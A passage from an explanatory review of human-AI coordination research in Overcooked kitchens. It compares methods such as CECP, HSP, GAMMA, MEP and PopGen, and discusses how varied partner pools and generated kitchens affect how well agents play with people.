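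Programs could also supply the persistent errors that training on hidden rewards tends to remove. For example, a program can make a partner always walk clockwise with a single rule that stays the same however the score changes. But a person or a language model has to think of each error first.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the cook

All of this work is based on the assumption that an agent needs better simulations of people to train with. Jha and colleagues trained an agent only with itself, in generated kitchens, and it did better with people than agents trained by fictitious co-play. If practice in many kitchens teaches an agent to cope with people, modelling their biases may be unnecessary.

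*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* takes this further with a method called CECP. It first trains six partners by self-play, each across many generated kitchens, and saves an early, a middle and a late version of each. The final agent then trains with these partners, again across many kitchens, to maximise

E[J(agent, partner; kitchen)] − λ · (error in predicting the next state),

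where the average runs over both kitchens and partners, and λ now weights the prediction error. The agent has to predict how the kitchen will look one step later. It can't do this well without anticipating its partner's move, so the extra term encourages it to learn about its partner.

The researchers recruited 73 people and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, where they played 200 timesteps with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE and Jha and colleagues' method. Participants also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. CECP had not trained in the test kitchen, although fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had. Those four methods failed almost completely when paired with other agents in another 100 unfamiliar kitchens.

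CECP's result seriously challenges the case for hidden rewards. All of its training partners were rewarded with points for soup, yet its agent did better with real people than four methods that trained in the test environment with pools of partners designed to be diverse.

However, the comparison didn't include HSP or GAMMA. CECP and, earlier, HSP both beat fictitious co-play and MEP when paired with people in Counter Circuit, so nobody knows which of the two is better there. GAMMA was left out even though two of its creators also worked on CECP.

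The test kitchens also left people little room to act on different preferences, because both have onions and no tomatoes. A participant who disliked onion soup could only make less of it. People could still differ in the routes they took, how they shared the work and how well they played. The generator varies the positions of the onions, pots and serving counter, but not the recipes. A kitchen like Distant Tomato would be a much harder test, because an agent trained in a million kitchens with only onion soup would not have learned that an onion could be the wrong thing to add.

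CECP also relies on human models to some extent. Its partners differ in convention and skill, and the agent adapts to these differences. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the agent stands near the right pot with another onion. With a well-trained partner, it usually uses the nearer pot, presumably because the partner can finish the other soup. With a poorly trained partner, it prefers to walk to the upper pot and make sure that at least one soup gets cooked. When the researchers used the same method to estimate people's skill from their games, the estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had.

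CECP's gain over Jha and colleagues' method suggests that training with varied partners still helps when the kitchens also vary. In a small foraging game where two agents must stop at the same goal, Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as CECP when both the partner and the goal positions were new. But CECP also adds the prediction task, and removing that task clearly lowered scores in games between independently trained agents. When Jha and colleagues tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, a standard network performed poorly. So varied partners may help only if the agent has some further reason to pay attention to them.

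Varying the kitchen takes far more computation at first. CECP's final agent trained for 3 billion steps. If each of its six partners trained for as long, the total is 21 billion, about 40 times what HSP uses for one kitchen. The same CECP agent works in any kitchen of that kind, while HSP training has to be repeated for each new one.

The two approaches can be combined, since a hidden reward for putting tomatoes in pots makes sense in any kitchen that has tomatoes. An experiment could use generated kitchens with two ingredients to compare training with partners that have hidden rewards against training with partners rewarded only for points. This would show whether partners' preferences still matter when the kitchens vary. It would also separate the effect of practising with partners that have different preferences from the effect of practising in unusual situations, which the HSP experiments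 couldn't do.

### How wide the pool should be

A pool of partners can easily be less varied than its size suggests. *PopGen* trained groups of four self-play policies for a game in which two players must meet at one of four landmarks. The policies in a group chose only 2.8 different landmarks on average, and in one group all four chose the same one.

They also measured how many different partners an Overcooked agent needs. Each agent trained with eight partners, which ran between one and eight different programs. With one or two programs, every agent failed completely with at least one of the four test partners. From three onwards, the score with the most difficult partner rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Adding the fourth program raised the average score by 34 percent, and adding more raised it only a little further.

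The number was probably as low as four because the test partners varied less than people do. Two of them only filled pots and two only served, so a few programs could cover everything the agent had to deal with. People also differ in the soup they want, the route they take and the mistakes they repeat, and each such difference multiplies the number of combinations.

How much a wider pool hurts the agent depends on how much of the training is spent with partners who resemble no real person. Suppose one partner in a pool of four spoils soups whenever it can. An agent that guards the pot makes 12 soups with this partner and 15 with an ordinary one. An agent that doesn't guard the pot makes none with the spoiler and 20 with an ordinary partner. If the spoiler appears in a share s of the games, guarding is better when 15(1 − s) + 12s is greater than 20(1 − s), or when s is above 5/17, about 29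 percent. If each partner is equally likely, s is 25 percent, so the agent learns not to guard and loses only practice time with ordinary partners.

*PopGen* and the original version of MEP, however, give the agent more practice with the partners it does worst with. In *PopGen*'s version, the four partners get 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the games, with the largest share going to the most difficult. The agent now learns to guard the pot, which loses it five soups in every game with an ordinary person. An agent with a memory could avoid most of this loss by guarding the pot only after the first spoiled soup, but it would have to learn both ways of playing. A rule that favours difficult partners is therefore safest when the agent might really meet every partner in the pool.

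To check how believable *PopGen*'s players were, the researchers had a language model grade each description for realism, relevance and detail, out of 15 in total. Writing descriptions one at a time gave the highest grade, 14.5, but the descriptions were much alike, with an average distance of 0.45 between them. *PopGen*'s procedure reached a distance of 0.73 with a grade of 12.7. The researchers argue that incoherent partners would teach an agent useless or harmful habits. This seems likely, but they didn't test it by training agents with low-graded partners.

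GAMMA's results with people are better evidence, because they include a narrow human source, a wide artificial one and a mixture. Partners learned from human recordings alone gave 60 points in Counter Circuit and 78 in the kitchen with two ingredients. Partners learned from the MEP pool gave 81 and 88. Moving that wide pool towards the recorded people gave 91 and 93. This last gain is less certain than the first, since it is only about 1.2 standard errors and the step included retraining the decoder as well as moving the centre. Still, the ranking of these scores suggests building a wide range first and then using a small amount of human data to choose where in that range to practise.

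The usual measures of variety are a poor substitute for this. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* compares pools by how much their members' actions differ in the same situation. CoMeDi's pool was the most varied in the standard kitchens, at 0.43, followed by MEP's at 0.34, fictitious co-play's at 0.31 and CECP's at 0.30, yet CECP had the best scores with people. In Liang and colleagues' kitchen, CoMeDi's pool never covered both kinds of soup.

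Moving a pool towards recorded people also has a drawback when those people were playing for points, because their own preferences may matter least then. Someone who prefers tomato soup may make onion soup because the experiment rewards it, and a model centred on her games will treat people who prefer tomato as rare. An agent meant for a home kitchen would need recordings of free play, like those from the first stage of Yu and colleagues' study, or some partners whose tastes come from outside the data.
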